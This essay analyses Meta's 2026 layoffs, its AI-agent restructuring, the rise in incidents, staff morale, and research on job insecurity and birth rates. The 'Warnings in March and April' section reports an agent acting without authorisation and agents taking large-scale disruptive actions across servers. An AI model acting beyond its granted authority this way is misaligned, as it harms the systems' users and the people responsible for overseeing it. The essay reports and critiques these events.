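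Even 26% is a high estimate of the agents' contribution, because it assumes they caused the entire rise. Meta had also hired more technical staff over the year, and some of the new features may have been very small. Then, in the spring, Meta moved thousands of engineers to other units, so a team could have shipped less simply because it had fewer people.

The figures also cover many kinds of teams. To test pods, Meta would have to compare units that used them with similar units that did not, and it has published no such comparison.

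The extra time spent on incidents reduces the gain further, but the size of the reduction depends on how much time incidents took before, which Meta has not disclosed. If they took 5% of everyone's working time, a 70% rise brings that to 8.5% and leaves about 4% less time for everything else. An infrastructure team that already spent 20% of its time on incidents would now spend 34% and lose more than a sixth of the time it had for other work.

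### Speeding up one step

Meta's best example of a useful agent helps explain why code grew so much faster than features. In April Meta (2026) described agents that find why its systems are wasting computing power. They can cut an investigation from about ten hours to about 30 minutes, then write a fix for a person to review. The programme that uses them has recovered hundreds of megawatts, though Meta does not say how much of that is due to the agents.

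The agents are twenty times as fast at that one step. But suppose reviewing, testing and releasing the fix takes another ten hours of people's time. The whole job then takes 10.5 hours instead of 20, so it is less than twice as fast. If agents also send the reviewers three times as many fixes, the fixes pile up, or the reviewers look at each one less carefully.

It is also a favourable example, because Meta can quickly measure whether a fix saved power. It can also quickly measure the results when agents test changes to what Instagram and Facebook recommend. Li told investors in July that these agents had launched more changes in the first half of the year and made engineers more productive, but she gave no figure. New features are harder to judge, because an agent can write one quickly, but somebody has to decide whether it is worth having, and that may not be clear for months.

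### Warnings in March and April

Infrastructure teams saw trouble well before the layoff. In March, an internal post noted "reliability warning signs". That same month, a Meta agent reportedly acted without authorisation (Law, 2026, *Meta Agentic AI Reportedly Goes Rogue; Acts Without Authorisation*). In April, another post said that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

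An engineer who has to change a setting on 5,000 servers will usually try it on a few first and stop if something breaks. An agent with the same instruction and permissions can change all 5,000 within minutes. Even if a person could have made the same mistake, the agent's does more damage before anyone notices.

Some executives in the industry think they can accept this because agents will repair the damage just as fast. Mitchell Hashimoto, founder of the software company HashiCorp, calls this attitude "AI psychosis" in a post that Orosz quotes. He compares it to an old argument among infrastructure engineers over whether to aim for fewer failures or faster recovery. He says fast recovery is valuable, but a company can't rely on it alone because its systems may look healthy when nobody understands them any more.

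Meta's figures give the optimists little support. If agents were making repairs cheap, staff time per incident should have fallen, and it rose by a fifth. The incidents may have been more serious than before, or the people who knew the systems may have left. It is also harder to fix code that no one on the team wrote. (Staff time is not the same as the time a system was down, which could have got shorter if more people worked on each incident.)

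### The Instagram breach

On 30 May, ten days after the layoff, hackers started taking over Instagram accounts by exploiting an AI customer-support tool. One was a dormant account from the Obama White House. Meta fixed the problem by 1 June.

The tool dealt with customers and did not write code, so the breach is not direct evidence about Meta's coding agents. Orosz does connect the breach to them. People at Meta told him that for two months it had been very common for one AI to write a change and another to review it, with no human input, and that the change behind the breach "looked like one of these". He also blames the staff losses in Instagram's Trust and Safety team, which would normally have been watching for attacks.

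This account is second-hand, and Meta had not published an explanation when he wrote in mid-June. If he is right about both causes, they are hard to separate. A full team might have caught the AI's mistake, but a depleted one might also have made the same mistake by hand. Either way, the breach is evidence against Project OT, because the plan called for both more AI-written code and fewer people to check it.

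Meta's chief information security officer, Guy Rosen, announced his departure the day after the fix. Orosz suspects a connection but has no evidence for one.

Meta kept some of the engineers it had meant to dismiss. In the UK, it had to consult staff before laying them off. Orosz heard in June that when the consultation ended, several infrastructure and security teams learned they would not lose any engineers after all. He does not give Meta's reason, but these were the teams that dealt with the incidents.

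### Zuckerberg's July forecast

Zuckerberg told staff at a meeting that Reuters reported on 2 July that the "trajectory of the agentic development" over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", and that Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". Marneedi (2026), in *Zuckerberg ‘Admits’ Meta’s Layoffs Were Ineffective*, quotes these remarks as proof that Meta's management runs on "vibes".

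Zuckerberg admitted less than that headline suggests. Agents can improve without their progress accelerating, and he did not say that they had stopped improving or that the layoff was a mistake. But he confirmed that the plan had depended on acceleration. He said that when executives started on it in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about tools like Claude Code, and that Meta's "top people" worried the company would adapt too slowly.

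Four weeks later, on the July earnings call, he was more positive. He told investors that AI was helping Meta's teams "ship faster" and named three new apps: Instagram Instants, Forum and Seller. The two accounts can both be true, because agents may speed up some work but not enough to justify smaller teams. But three apps are weak evidence that work is faster unless we know how long they would have taken before.

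In August Bosworth also spoke as if the gains were real. *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off* (Stan, 2026) reports that when an employee asked whether the gains could mean more time off, Bosworth called the question "very dumb" and said the gains should go into building more products. This is hard to reconcile with the layoff, because a company that wants to turn every gain into more products could have used the people it had just dismissed.

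At the July staff meeting Zuckerberg also predicted that agents would bring more benefits within three to six months, or between early October 2026 and early January 2027. As of early December, a month of that period remains. He did not say how Meta would measure the benefits, so he could claim success after almost any improvement.

Meta's latest results do not show whether the AI agents did the work. In October Zuckerberg said that the company was "seeing velocity across the board", and Meta announced Muse Wonder, which he called its first frontier model. But Meta gave no new figures for features or incidents. The 26% rise in revenue does not show that its engineers are working faster, since better-targeted ads can also raise revenue.

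The company hasn't given up on agents. In September it was pressing its staff to use a new one, and Gergely reports that it had moved its internal communication to Slack partly because agents work better with it.

### What other companies found

Agents did improve quickly elsewhere in 2026. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in March its agents completed, without help, 23% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. In October they completed 46%.

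A doubling like this in the success rate can more than double the net time saved. Suppose someone gives an agent ten tasks of three hours each, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failures from scratch. At a 23% success rate, the agent saves 6.9 hours of work but checking takes 5 hours, so the net gain is 1.9 hours out of 30, or 6%. At 46%, the net gain is 8.8 hours, or 29%, more than four times as much.

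By the same arithmetic, a team could do without 60% of its people if agents succeeded about 77% of the time. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves its models to users. The coding work is closer to what Meta's infrastructure teams do. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the agents' success rate across all the researchers' work is probably lower.

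The agents are also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, which is more than many engineers cost. OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, but Meta has to pay for the models it buys from other companies, though it may get a discount.

Google DeepMind's experience was more like Meta's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that by October AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International (2026). He may have been referring to newer results, or using a looser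 standard than the October report.

Smaller companies also had mixed results. Gergely wrote in September that Anthropic and the software startup Linear were trying out agents that fix bugs automatically. The agents worked better than anyone might have expected not long before, but people still had to review the code. He also mentioned a human-resources software startup with 70 engineers, where one engineer runs each project. The startup says this works well, which supports Zuckerberg's idea that one talented person can do a team's work. But it is judging its own results, and it doesn't have to keep a service running for billions of users.

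### Wrong about 2026, perhaps not about 2027

Meta's leaders correctly expected AI to produce much of the company's code, but they were wrong to think that this would soon let many teams shrink by more than half. Their own feature count supports a cut of about a quarter at most, and the rise in incidents suggests that a safe cut would have been smaller, especially in infrastructure and security.

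Part of that error was timing. If agents elsewhere can go from 23% to 46% in seven months, they may reach in 2027 the level Meta was counting on, at least for work that a test or measurement can check. Zuckerberg's forecast could then be only a few months off.

Better agents will not solve every problem with small teams, though. Even if agents handle nine alerts out of ten, someone who understands the system well enough to fix it has to be on call for the tenth. In a small pod, each engineer will still be on call often. As agents take over the routine repairs, engineers also get less practice for the difficult ones.

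Meta could have learned much of this before it laid anyone off. It had pods running in 2025 and could have spent six months comparing their features, incidents and on-call hours with those of ordinary teams. Instead it planned two waves of cuts early in 2026, and Bosworth's figures came out inside the company only after the first wave.

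## Why the fear outlasted the layoff

Many of the people still at Meta in the summer of 2026 remained afraid for their jobs, though they had two reasons to feel safer than in the spring. Zuckerberg had told them he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year, and he had admitted that AI agents were improving more slowly than he had hoped. But staff had also read a Reuters report in April, summarised by Politis, that Meta planned further cuts later in the year.

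### Morale in numbers

Meta's Pulse survey asks staff twice a year how they feel about the company. The favourable score fell from 74% to 55%, according to internal figures that Reuters reported and TechSpot repeats.

The layoff could have lowered the score a little by removing contented people. If 74 of every 100 employees were favourable, and all ten who lost their jobs were among them, the score among the other 90 would be 71%. Even in this extreme case, about 16 points of the fall would have to come from people changing their minds.

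The score covers more than fear of layoffs. Around the time Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021, the survey asked staff about the company's effect on the world, and half thought it was good, according to Varnham O'Regan and Toonkel in *Does Facebook Make the World Better?* An engineer who resented the tracking software but felt sure of her job could have lowered the 2026 score as much as a colleague who expected to be laid off.

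Meta's staff had also been unhappy after the cuts of 2022 and 2023. An article republished by Digital Planet, a research programme at Tufts University, describes a company survey from spring 2023. Only 26% of respondents had confidence in the leadership, down five points from the previous October, and the share who felt valued fell 15 points, to 43%. The 19-point fall in 2026 is bigger than either, though the questions differ.

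On 2 June, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff that morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been" and that the "vibes are off", according to Weisberger (2026), in *Meta lays off thousands, monitors workers, increases the snack budget*. He was speaking at a weekly question-and-answer session called "Tuesdays with Boz". IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own CTO Says Worker Morale Has Hit a Historic Low* dropped his qualification and called morale the worst in nearly two decades. It also reported that he had compared the mood with the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, which revealed that a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Bosworth was in charge of the AI transformation, so he had little reason to exaggerate how badly staff had taken it.

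Posts on Blind are a poorer guide, because people choose whether to write them. If unhappy employees were four times as likely to post as contented ones, they would write 58% of the posts when they made up 26% of the staff, and 77% when they made up 45%. A reader would correctly conclude that the mood had got worse but would badly overestimate how many people were unhappy. Ratings that employees volunteer have the same problem. Myle, in *Meta Exec Admits Employees Feel Crushed by Zuckerberg’s Leadership*, reports that Meta's "culture scores" have fallen 39% since a peak in 2024, but this should not be treated as a second measurement of what Pulse measures.

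Internal posts give some idea of the tone. While the March layoff reports circulated, executives mostly avoided discussing them with ordinary staff. Employees replied to executives' posts with pictures of elephants, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026), presumably a reference to the phrase "the elephant in the room." Another employee posted a meme from the television comedy *The Office* that read "0 days since our last nonsense," according to The Straits Times.

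### "Not expect other company-wide layoffs this year"

Zuckerberg gave his assurance in a memo after the May layoff, writing that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year". This is a forecast, though news reports often call it a promise. Zuckerberg decides whether there are more layoffs, and he could order one in December even if he truly had not expected to in May.

He repeated it in a second memo, which Reuters reported on 12 June. Paul and Babu (2026), in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Made 'Mstakes' in AI Workforce Shift*, quote him as writing that "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more". He said he was focused on providing "as much stability as possible" but did not want to "overpromise", because Meta could not control how the world was changing.

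This was probably honest, but it was strange for a frightened employee to read. Zuckerberg had decided on the layoff himself, at a profitable company he controls. If he attributes the next layoff to forces outside his control, staff can't learn much about it from what he says he intends.

The memo also explained why Meta had moved so many people into AI work. Creating those roles, he wrote, had let Meta shrink its teams knowing that if it had cut too deeply somewhere, "we could transfer some people back". So the several thousand transferred employees were partly a reserve, in jobs that Meta did not necessarily intend to last. Keeping them was kinder than dismissing them and hiring again, and Meta did say it would try to find them new roles.

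The assurance covers only one kind of job loss:

| Way of losing a job at Meta | Covered by the assurance? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide layoff in 2026 | Yes, as an expectation | The second wave, which Zuckerberg had called off |
| Company-wide layoff in 2027 | No | None announced |
| Cuts in one division or country | No | AI division, October 2025; France, November 2026 |
| Dismissals for poor performance | No | February 2025 |

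Dismissals for performance could affect thousands of people. In January 2025 Zuckerberg planned to cut around 3,600 people this way, about 5% of the workforce, according to Fortune. The same share of today's remaining staff would be about 3,400 people. Project OT had also included such dismissals, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*. Someone dismissed for a low rating may not care much that it wasn't part of a company-wide layoff.

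### The French departures

The assurance did not cover the kind of cut that Meta was planning in France in November. La Lettre's *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026) reported on 4 November that the French subsidiary was finalising a plan for about 100 of its 300 employees to leave. The company is using a *rupture conventionnelle collective*, a collective agreement under which employees volunteer to leave. *Meta supprime un tiers de ses effectifs en France* (Ficca, 2026) gives 100 as the upper limit.

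The terms for employees who volunteer to resign are good. *Meta also invites employees to resign* (Williams, 2026) reports that they would receive 2.15 months' salary for each year at Meta, up to ten months of "mobility leave" at 80% of gross pay while they look for other work, and money for retraining or starting a business. Someone with five years at the company would get nearly 11 months' salary, not counting pay during the leave. Under the severance terms published for the May layoff, a colleague with the same service would have received about six months' base pay.

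Meta presented the proposal to workers' representatives, and French officials still had to approve an agreement. Employees could register interest until 5 November. French law doesn't let a company use this kind of agreement to dismiss people if too few volunteer, so a Paris employee who wants to stay has much more control than an American waiting for an email. Staying may still be uncomfortable if a third of the office goes. Williams adds that 88 people had already left in an earlier round, and that the new plan would reduce the French workforce to little more than half of the 358 people it had at the start of 2024.

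The one hundred people are volunteers and make up about 0.15% of Meta's remaining staff, so Zuckerberg's statement was still accurate. In France, though, the cut could be more than three times as deep as the company-wide layoff in May. La Lettre linked it to the 10% reduction Meta announced in April, which would make it a late part of the same reorganisation.

No second company-wide layoff had followed by early December, and predictions about 2027 are so far inference. In August, Reuters could not find out what further restructuring Meta had in mind, and the engineers who talk to Gergely are predicting a layoff rather than passing on news of one. The infrastructure engineer who left for a startup thought Meta still had "more bloat" and guessed that Zuckerberg would therefore cut again. However, the period in which Zuckerberg expects no layoffs ends in less than four weeks, and nobody has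 extended it.

Pay becomes less certain at about the same time. Meta's share price was around $200 in March 2022 and March 2023, when many engineers received the share grants that make up part of their pay. It was about $540 when Gergely wrote in the summer. An engineer granted $400,000 of shares at $200 each, spread over four years, receives 500 shares a year. The engineer expected these to be worth $100,000 a year, but at $540 each they are worth $270,000. If a new grant of $100,000 a year replaces the old one, the engineer's pay falls by $170,000 a year, even though the new grant has the same initial value as the old one. Some engineers told Gergely that they expected many more resignations unless the new grants were unusually large. This is qualitative insecurity, and it affects people who may be in no danger of dismissal.

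### What happens to people who keep their jobs

Psychologists have studied job insecurity for decades, mostly by asking people how secure they feel and comparing their answers with measures such as trust and mental health. *No Security* (Sverke, Hellgren and Näswall, 2002) combined 72 such studies, covering 86 separate samples of workers. People who felt less secure tended to trust their employer less (a correlation of about −0.5), feel less committed to it (about −0.4) and be more likely to want to leave (about 0.3). They also tended to have worse mental health and perform worse, but these correlations were weaker, at around −0.2.

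A correlation of −0.5 means that insecurity and trust share about a quarter of their variation (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). For −0.2, the figure is only 4%. So an insecure employee is quite likely to distrust the company but may still work about as well as anyone else. The effects on behaviour were worse for manual workers than for others, which is mildly reassuring for a company with many engineers. Most studies of this kind can't separate cause from effect very well, because people who are depressed or doing badly at work have reasons to feel insecure.

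*Repeated Downsizing Contact* (Moore, Grunberg and Greenberg, 2004) found no evidence that repeated layoffs make people resilient. It studied 1,244 employees at a large manufacturer that had made several rounds of cuts. Those with more exposure to layoffs felt less secure, were more inclined to quit, and reported more depression and health problems, though some of them may have worked in departments that were unpleasant for other reasons.

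Lulala Chen, an engineer at Meta's headquarters, has been through about six rounds of layoffs in six years. Chen described them in an October report from Taiwan, TVBS's *挺過6波裁員還是有壓力！AI席捲矽谷 科技巨頭員工的生存焦慮*, whose title says that people still feel pressure after surviving six layoffs. The account is unusual because it names the employee. News of one round leaked a month or two early, and people spent the time trying to work out whether it would affect their department. The layoff emails usually came at four in the morning. Dismissed colleagues could lose access to their accounts so quickly that there was no chance to say goodbye.

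Chen also said that colleagues who lost their jobs had not performed worse than others, and that nobody knew why Meta had picked them. Employees who know the rule behind a layoff can relax afterwards if it doesn't apply to them, but those who can't work it out learn almost nothing about the next round from surviving this one. In July, in answer to a lawsuit, Meta told a court that it had used seven criteria in May, but an employee still can't tell how much weight a director gave to each.

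Low control has a similar effect, and in May executives decided who was laid off and who was reassigned. In a memo quoted by BenefitsPRO (2026), Bosworth acknowledged that leaders had "undermined the trust" employees placed in their own expertise and career growth. Other companies have this problem too. BenefitsPRO cites a Gallup finding that 29% of US employees think their leaders don't communicate clearly, honestly or consistently.

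### Layoffs and later resignations

*Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs* (Trevor and Nyberg, 2008) compared layoffs with later resignations at US companies that had applied for Fortune magazine's list of the best employers. Laying off 1% of the workforce was associated with a 31% rise in the resignation rate.

Suppose a company of 1,000 people, where 100 normally resign each year, lays off ten. Resignations then rise to about 131, so the company also loses 31 people it wanted to keep. The effect can't keep growing in proportion to the size of the layoff, because a 10% layoff would then quadruple resignations, so the study's figure shouldn't be applied directly to Meta. Even small cuts at Meta may still cause resignations among people the company wanted to keep.

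Trevor and Nyberg found a smaller effect where companies gave employees ways to challenge decisions or benefits that tied them to the job, and a larger effect where training made people more employable elsewhere. On this account, Meta's staff are about as free to leave as anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI were hiring from Meta in the summer and could match its pay. Gergely confirmed three cases in which Meta offered a stock grant of more than $1 million to keep an engineer who had an offer from Anthropic. Two engineers refused the grant. The third accepted it, then left for Anthropic a month later and gave up the shares.

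Long-serving engineers told Gergely that Meta had previously let people leave without making a counter-offer, so the grants suggest that the company took the resignations seriously. But the seven high-ranking engineers he spoke to knew of no such offers to people at middle or senior level, two or three ranks below the most senior recipients. Rewarding the best engineers for threatening to leave also teaches everyone else that loyalty is worth less than a rival's offer, and Gergely calls the result a "mercenary" culture.

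The infrastructure engineer described a "doom loop" in which low morale leaves highly paid engineers unmotivated, the organisation slows down, and executives then see more bloat to cut. The engineer also reported "almost zero productivity across teams", which must be an exaggeration, since Meta was still releasing products and its revenue was growing fast. But it is plausible that a layoff could make the remaining staff less productive, and that their low productivity could become the reason for the next layoff.

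Yann LeCun's departure doesn't belong in this story, though reports about Meta's unhappy staff often mention it. LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research since 2013, left to start a company at the end of 2025, well before the May layoff. Meta had by then put him under the much younger Alexandr Wang.

### Fear of AI in particular

American workers were worried about AI before Meta's layoff. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 employed adults in October 2024 for *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use in the Workplace* (2025). Of these, 52% felt worried about how workplaces might use AI in the future, 32% thought it would lead to fewer job opportunities for them in the long run, and 6% expected more. Most did not work in technology, and the survey took place before the AI agents of 2026.

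Chen told TVBS that employees at technology companies worry more specifically about whether their product has enough to do with AI to survive a reorganisation, and whether they are keeping up with colleagues who use AI tools well. The first worry has little to do with how good an engineer is. Someone can work hard on a product for years and then find that the company's priorities have changed.

Chen nevertheless doubts that AI caused the layoffs, because its efficiency gains are not yet big enough to replace the people dismissed. Chen thinks the layoffs are better explained by Meta having grown too large, higher interest rates and the cost of investing in AI. This explanation fits Meta's figures fairly well but doesn't offer employees much comfort, because a company can cut jobs to pay for AI whether or not the AI works.

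Economists can't tell Meta's employees how AI will affect employment either. Ravi Bapna, dean of the business school at Santa Clara University, cites a London School of Economics review of 74 papers whose estimates of the effect ranged from a 20% fall to a 20% rise. He calls this "conclusively inconclusive". He is more confident that employment is falling for entry-level workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. A young engineer laid off from Meta would therefore have more to fear from the job market than an experienced one.

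### Snacks, advertising and unions

Meta responded by increasing budgets for travel, events and snacks, and it planned a large hackathon in July to bring teams together. It also said it would cap managers at about 20 direct reports, move staff between managers less often, and let people in Applied AI apply for other roles, according to Recruiting News Network.

The second group of changes was more useful, as CXM's *Meta’s Employee Morale Crisis* argues, because it gave people back some say over their work. CXM quotes the industry analyst Josh Bersin, who says workers "don't want any more perks" and would rather have fair pay, flexibility and some assurance of a long-term career. A guarantee of no company-wide layoffs before the end of 2027 would have addressed the fear much more directly, but it would also have limited Zuckerberg's options when he thought AI might change the company again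 within months.

The cap on direct reports could also make ratings fairer, and so make dismissals for performance less frightening.

Meta also ran an advertising campaign saying that it was "betting on people", alongside Zuckerberg's long essay on the future of AI. Employees could compare that slogan with Reuters's 26 August report on Project OT. The two don't strictly conflict, since a company can bet on people and still want fewer of them, but the slogan was unlikely to reassure anyone who had watched a tenth of their colleagues leave that year.

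Reuters found that labour organising among employees gathered pace during the protests, and TechSpot, The Next Web and People Matters repeat this. They give no membership figures and name no union, so it's hard to say whether dozens of people were involved or thousands. The petition against the tracking software is a better-documented sign that staff were willing to act together, but signing a petition takes much less commitment than joining a union.

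Natalie Mead, a former Facebook engineer, argues for a union in *How I Fell Through the Cracks at Meta* (2026). She recalls that when she joined in 2013, she chose between health insurers and pension accounts on her first day and hardly noticed the disability policy among the options. Facebook had no union, and engineers weren't asking for one. At 27 she developed chronic migraines, and that policy suddenly determined her income. She thinks a union would have helped her more than anything else.

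Her argument is about illness, but it applies to layoffs too. Good pay and free meals looked like security while Meta wanted its engineers, and Meta could withdraw both. A union contract could require more notice or set rules for choosing whom to dismiss, but it couldn't make Meta need as many people as before. Consultation helped some engineers in Britain, where Meta withdrew a good share of its layoff notices, though by then the recipients were already looking for other jobs.

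### Was the fear greater than the risk?

There is a good case that the fear was out of proportion to the danger. The infrastructure engineer put the chance of dismissal at 50% when the average was 10%. After May the danger fell sharply, at least for a while. There was no company-wide layoff between August and Christmas, and by August the money Meta was offering engineers made it plain that the company needed to keep them. Losing the job would also have been less of a disaster for many of them than for most workers, given the severance and the demand from other AI companies.

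This case is strong for the rest of 2026 and gets weaker over longer periods. Suppose that everyone at Meta faced the average risk in each of the large rounds since November 2022. The chance of losing the job was then about 13% in November 2022, 13% in March 2023, 5% in February 2025, 1% in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. The chance of surviving all five was:

0.87 × 0.87 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.64

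So more than a third of such employees would have lost their jobs in about four years, or roughly one in ten per year. If that rate continued, an employee would have a 41% chance of being laid off within five years and a 65% chance within ten. Individual risks vary widely, and Meta may well cut less in future than it did then. But an employee who expected to lose her job at some point was not being irrational, even if she was wrong to expect it by Christmas.

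The spring also looks safer in hindsight than it was. Until the night before the layoff, executives were planning a second wave, and one of them had projected total losses of about a quarter of the staff or more. An employee who guessed 25% in April would have been close to the company's plans at the time, even though the guess would have seemed too gloomy by the end of the year. The engineer's 50% was too high for Meta as a whole, but not obviously absurd for someone on a team that executives were considering cutting by 60%.

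## What fear of losing a job does to decisions about children

Having a child commits a parent for about two decades, but Zuckerberg's assurance that he expected no more company-wide layoffs covered a little over seven months. A couple who conceived the day after the May layoff would expect their baby in February 2027, about six weeks after that period ended.

People can postpone having a child, but they can't reverse the decision once they have one. *A Natural Experiment on Job Insecurity and Fertility in France* (Clark and Lepinteur, 2020) cites economic models in which this leads people who are unsure of their future income to delay a birth or give up on it. Highly paid people face this problem too, because they often have mortgages and childcare plans that depend on their salaries.

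### What a dismissal during pregnancy takes away

Severance delays the loss of income, but not long enough to cover a pregnancy and parental leave. Under the terms Barrientos reports, an employee with five years at Meta gets 26 weeks' base pay. With the nine weeks' notice that some people had in May, that makes about eight months of pay, while a pregnancy followed by six months of leave takes 15 months. A laid-off employee also stops receiving new shares, which are a large part of many engineers' pay.

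Health insurance in the United States usually comes with the job. A laid-off employee can normally keep her coverage for a while, but she may have to pay the whole premium herself. She also loses Meta's paid leave, and a new employer doesn't owe her job-protected leave under federal law until she has worked there for a year. If she is on a work visa, she may have only 60 days to find a new sponsor.

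An anonymous Blind user quoted by TechStory wrote that Meta dismissed her in an earlier round of layoffs, two days before her maternity leave was due to start and while she was on an H-1B work visa. Nobody has confirmed her account. The case of Elana Reman Safner, a product lawyer in Washington, D.C., is better documented, and she spoke publicly under her own name. According to Storyboard18's *Meta layoffs*, she returned from six months' maternity leave in November 2024 and lost her job in the "performance-based" cuts the following February. She said she had never been rated below "Meets All" in more than three years.

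### Meta's parental leave and fertility benefits

Employees have to weigh these risks against benefits that make Meta a good place to have a child, as long as they keep their jobs. The Difference Engine (2023), an Arizona State University project that rates companies on how they treat women, reported that Meta gave four months' paid leave after a birth or adoption and helped pay for fertility treatment. In March 2024, Men Having Babies, a group that supports gay men who want to become fathers, listed the benefits company Progyny as managing Meta's fertility benefits. Meta may have changed its terms since.

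On Fairygodboss, a site where women review employers, one Meta employee said the company offered 24 weeks of paid leave and another said 16, which is close to the four months reported in 2023. Employees who give birth may get extra medical leave, which would explain the 24 weeks and Safner's six months, but neither reviewer says so.

On a base salary of $200,000, 16 weeks of paid leave is worth about $61,500 and 24 weeks about $92,300. An employee who waits to have a child until she has left Meta loses that pay unless her next employer offers as much leave. Fertility treatment makes the choice harder because it can take several attempts over many months, and losing her job between attempts may end her insurance coverage for it.

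### The chance of losing the job within 15 months

The size of the risk depends on how long she needs the job to last. Assume that everyone at Meta faces the same yearly risk of dismissal and that it stays constant. The chance of keeping the job for a given number of years is then the yearly chance of keeping it, raised to the power of that number. Fifteen months is 1.25 years, so the chance of losing the job in that time is:

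At 10% a year: 1 − 0.90^1.25 ≈ 12%

At 25% a year: 1 − 0.75^1.25 ≈ 30%

Ten per cent is roughly Meta's yearly average since late 2022. The higher figure is close to what executives had in mind in the spring, but it overstates the actual cuts because Zuckerberg called off the second round.

| Period in which she needs the job | Risk of 10% a year | Risk of 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (9 months) | 8% | 19% |
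| Pregnancy and six months' leave | 12% | 30% |
| The same, after six months of trying to conceive | 17% | 40% |
| Pregnancy and the child's first five years | 45% | 81% |

Assuming a constant risk is a simplification, since Meta dismisses people in rounds. If it held one round a year and dismissed 10% of employees each time, a 15-month period would have a 75% chance of containing one round and a 25% chance of containing two, so the risk would be either 10% or 19%. The average is still 12%, but someone who knew the dates could plan around them.

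Equal risk is the less realistic assumption, because the May layoff hit some teams much harder than others. An employee who believed Zuckerberg could also treat the rest of 2026 as safe. For a pregnancy that began in early August, that leaves about ten months in which the employee could be laid off, and the risk falls to 8% at the lower rate and 21% at the higher one.

If the yearly risk stays at 12%, waiting doesn't help, because a woman who postpones having children for a year faces the same risk when she starts. She has reason to wait if she expects the risk to fall, perhaps because she will know by then whether her team has survived another round of layoffs, or because she plans to move to a safer employer. That expectation could explain why an employee would give up on children only "while I'm at Meta".

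If she moved to another employer, she would start again with no service behind her, and length of service was one of the criteria Meta said it used to choose whom to lay off in May. She would also be older, and conception gets harder with age.

### What happens to births after a job loss

The best evidence comes from workplace closures in Europe. Everyone loses their job in a closure, so job loss doesn't depend on whether a woman was thinking of leaving or having a baby. Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer (2008), in *Clash of Career and Family*, used Austrian records to follow women aged 18 to 35 whose firms closed between 1990 and 1998. They compared about 8,400 cases of job loss with some 213,000 cases of women whose firms stayed open, and left out anyone already well into a pregnancy.

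The women who lost their jobs had 5–10% fewer births over the next three years, and the gap was about as large after six. That is two to four fewer births per 100 women over six years. Nearly all of the drop came from white-collar and better-paid women. Blue-collar women and the lowest-paid third had about as many children as before.

Lost income doesn't seem to explain the drop in births. Only 36% of the women were unemployed for even a day in the year after the closure, and Del Bono and colleagues found that unemployment did not reduce births any further. They think the women were protecting their careers. Someone who changes firms has to build up skills and a reputation again, and pay grows fastest in the first years of a job, so having a baby then costs her more in later earnings. Employers may also hesitate to hire a pregnant woman or the mother of a small child, and the researchers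 could not fully separate the two explanations with their data.

Del Bono and colleagues found that a job loss lowered births by at least as much as longer parental leave raised them. When Austria extended leave from one year to two in 1990, births of second children rose by 4.9% over three years.

The Finnish evidence also suggests that careers matter more than money. Huttunen and Kellokumpu (2016), in *The Effect of Job Displacement on Couples' Fertility Decisions*, studied couples in which one partner lost a job in a closure. Couples had three fewer children for every 100 women who lost their jobs, but the number of children did not change when the man lost his job.

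An earlier version of the work (Huttunen and Kellokumpu, 2012) places the closures in 1991–1993, during a recession in which Finnish unemployment rose from 3% to 17%. Two years later, women who had lost their jobs were earning €3,900 a year less than similar women who had not, and men €6,500 less. If couples had fewer children because they were short of money, the men's job losses should have had the larger effect. The earlier version puts the overall drop at four children per 100 women, and at about five among highly educated women.

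A man's job loss can also affect births. Huttunen and Kellokumpu report that the Austrian researchers also studied a small group of men and found a slightly smaller drop in births than for women. They also describe a US study by Lindo (2010), in which births rose soon after a husband lost his job and fell in the third to eighth years. Over the whole period, births fell slightly, but the drop could have been due to chance.

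### Postponed births and births that never happen

A drop in births over a few years can mean that people are having fewer children, or only that they are having them later. Del Bono and colleagues could not tell which, because they followed the women for six years. They point out that postponing children often leads to having fewer, partly for biological reasons.

Huttunen and Kellokumpu followed their couples for eleven years, and the gap had not closed by the end. A woman who was 35 when her workplace closed was 46 by then and unlikely to have more children, while a woman who was 22 was only 33 and may have caught up later. The drop was statistically clear only among women over 27, who had less time to make up for a delay. On this evidence, an engineer in her mid-thirties who waits three years for a safer job runs a greater risk of never having the child than a new graduate who does the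 same.

### When people keep their jobs but fear losing them

Most people at Meta in August had not lost a job, so the French study is closer to their situation. Clark and Lepinteur used a tax that French firms paid when they laid off older workers. In January 1999 the government raised it for firms with 50 or more employees, but not for smaller ones. The increase made older workers at the larger firms more expensive to dismiss, which put their younger colleagues at greater risk.

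Clark and Lepinteur compared workers in the two kinds of firm before and after the change. All were under 50, lived with a partner and had permanent private-sector jobs. In the larger firms, satisfaction with job security fell modestly, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The share who had a new child in a given year fell by four percentage points, from about 7% to about 3%.

Several checks support the result. Births had followed the same trend in both kinds of firm before the change, and they did not fall similarly in Spain, Italy or Denmark, which had no such reform. The effect also disappeared once Clark and Lepinteur accounted for how secure people felt, as expected if insecurity was the cause.

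The size of the effect is much less certain. The 1,040 people in the study had roughly 320 births between them. In the published version, Clark and Lepinteur estimate the drop at 3.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 6.6, so the true drop could be anywhere from a tenth of births to nearly all of them. It would be surprising if such a modest loss of confidence cut births by more than half. The data also end in 2001, so some people may only have delayed having children.

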